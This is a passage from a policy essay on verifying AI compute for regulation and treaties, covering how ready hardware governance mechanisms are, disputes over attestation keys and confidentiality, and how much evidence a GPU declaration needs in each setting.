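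The technical layers are much further from ready. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Encouragingly, they outline a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but these solutions are untested.

### Which hardware mechanisms are ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI, using published work on each. Some mechanisms have versions with different ratings, so the table simplifies a little.

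| Rating | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
| Deployable now | Providers' billing and technical records; recognising training jobs when the operator cooperates; rough power monitoring; customs data; physical inspection; refusing service; export controls; legal reporting of compute |
| Near-term | Identity checks on customers; location checks by network delay; chip registries; recognising training jobs when the operator tries to hide them |
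| Needs research | Counters for operations on the chip; hardware attestation of what a job did; cryptographic records of a training run; separate tamper-proof processors that police the chip; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; chips with built-in limits on their connections to other chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Most of those in the top row monitor cooperative companies or apply administrative penalties. Ansari cites one estimate that counters and other governance features on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A project started today would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari also warns that these controls work best while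 a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which may not last until the research is done.

A "deployable" method may still be unreliable. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

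Location checks are fairly cheap. One analysis that Ansari cites puts the cost at under $1 million over several years, using a few dozen servers at known locations. Those estimates are for checks that run as software on existing chips, and such checks have the relay problems described earlier.

The rating for hardware attestation is slightly out of date. Ansari says its main limitation is that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't cover several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA now supports it across eight GPUs on some Blackwell boards. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, so hardware attestation probably still belongs in the research row.

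These are reasons to design data centres so that inspectors can verify them later. Network taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures all need space, cabling and access, and it is easier to include them in the original design than to shut down a running hall to add them. Baker and colleagues also want small clusters that both sides can guard, where inspectors could rerun samples of a country's computing work. These clusters would also need a building.

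The counterargument is that a company would be paying now to prepare for a treaty that may never exist, and might install the wrong equipment because so few of these devices have been tested. Some versions can also be added to existing chips, so there is less reason to install them early. It probably makes sense to start with measures that are useful anyway, such as separate power meters for each hall, accessible cabling and an inventory with the identifier of every GPU. Specialised taps can wait until someone has tried to defeat them.

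### Who sees the evidence, and whose keys sign it

Better evidence usually requires companies to reveal more, and they have good reasons to object. Competitors could use a full inventory to work out how much a company can train, and a saboteur could use a list of large clusters and their addresses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

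A regulator can learn quite a lot without seeing a customer's data. Heim and colleagues argue that it can estimate the type and size of a job from non-confidential records. BIS proposed to treat everything in its cluster reports as confidential, which would protect companies but prevent outsiders from spotting mistakes. As a compromise, the provider could publish a hash of its inventory, as in Akash's draft rules, and show the full list only to an inspector.

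Confidential computing might eventually let a company prove claims about a training run without revealing the model. For now, checking more than the type and size of a job generally requires access to its code and data, so a rule that requires such a check must also specify who gets access.

The other dispute is about the keys used in hardware attestation, which on most AI accelerators ultimately depends on a key that an American company installed. This is convenient for an American regulator because the keys are already in the chips and only a few companies would have to cooperate. NVIDIA would also lose a great deal if customers stopped trusting its signatures.

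But a regulator who relies on NVIDIA's software to find diverted chips is asking the company to report on its own customers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Physical inspections by someone else would make the regulator less dependent on NVIDIA.

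An American root of trust is much harder to defend in a treaty between the US and China. China would have to believe that no American agency could obtain the keys or order a false signature, and the US would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Remote off-switches would make this distrust worse. Ansari thinks the main objection to them is political, because whoever controls them gains leverage over every country that uses the chips. NVIDIA built Fleet Intelligence without the ability to disable a GPU, partly to avoid such concerns.

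Several measures could partly solve this problem. Both sides could vet taps and sensors outside the chip, so that neither has to trust the other's processor. Engineers could use open designs for the security hardware, though someone would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the design. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, since no equipment will resist a determined state forever. A broken seal doesn't prove a violation, but it gives the other side grounds to demand an explanation.

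### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence a relying party needs depends on what a false declaration would cost, and on who would benefit from it.

| Use of the declaration | What happens if it is false | Reasonable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search filter on a marketplace | A customer wastes a short rental | A self-declared label in standard terms, with a way to report errors |
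| Purchase contract | The buyer overpays for months | A precise signed declaration, tests on delivery and unannounced repeats |
| Legal duty | A company escapes a licence or a safety rule | A dated declaration with penalties, cross-checks against other records, and random inspections |
| Treaty | A rival gains a military or economic lead | Several independent layers, and a search for undeclared sites |

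A marketplace can let customers filter by GPU model using only the labels that providers declare. Renting eight H200s costs about $37 an hour at the median price, so a customer misled by a label can test the cards, complain and leave without losing much. Marketplaces should still show which labels are self-declared, because a customer might otherwise rely on an unverified "H200" label when signing a year-long contract.

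In a purchase contract, the buyer can turn the declaration into an acceptance test. For the Sofia machine, the contract could name the product and memory size, require eight different device identifiers, and make payment conditional on all eight cards passing a memory test at the same time. It should also let the buyer repeat the test without notice and state what the provider owes after a failure. A public body buying thousands of GPUs can use the same terms but test a random sample of cards, as long as its own staff choose the sample.

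When a provider declares that it has passed a threshold that triggers a legal duty, the claim is usually believable without further proof, since few companies would say so if it weren't true. Regulators should be suspicious of declarations that would free a provider from a duty. Those with few inspectors should therefore accept reports from operators who say they are above the threshold, and spend their time on those who say they are just below it, claim an exclusion or never file. Current rules make this distinction only in part.

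A government that gave subsidies or faster permits to providers with a certain label would have to check the label about as carefully as a buyer would, because these benefits would give providers a reason to fake it.

Under a treaty, no state should relax a restriction on itself because of a rival's declaration alone. But a state can reasonably ask for that declaration on the treaty's first day, years before hardware exists to verify it, and start comparing it with satellite images, chip sales and accounts from former staff.
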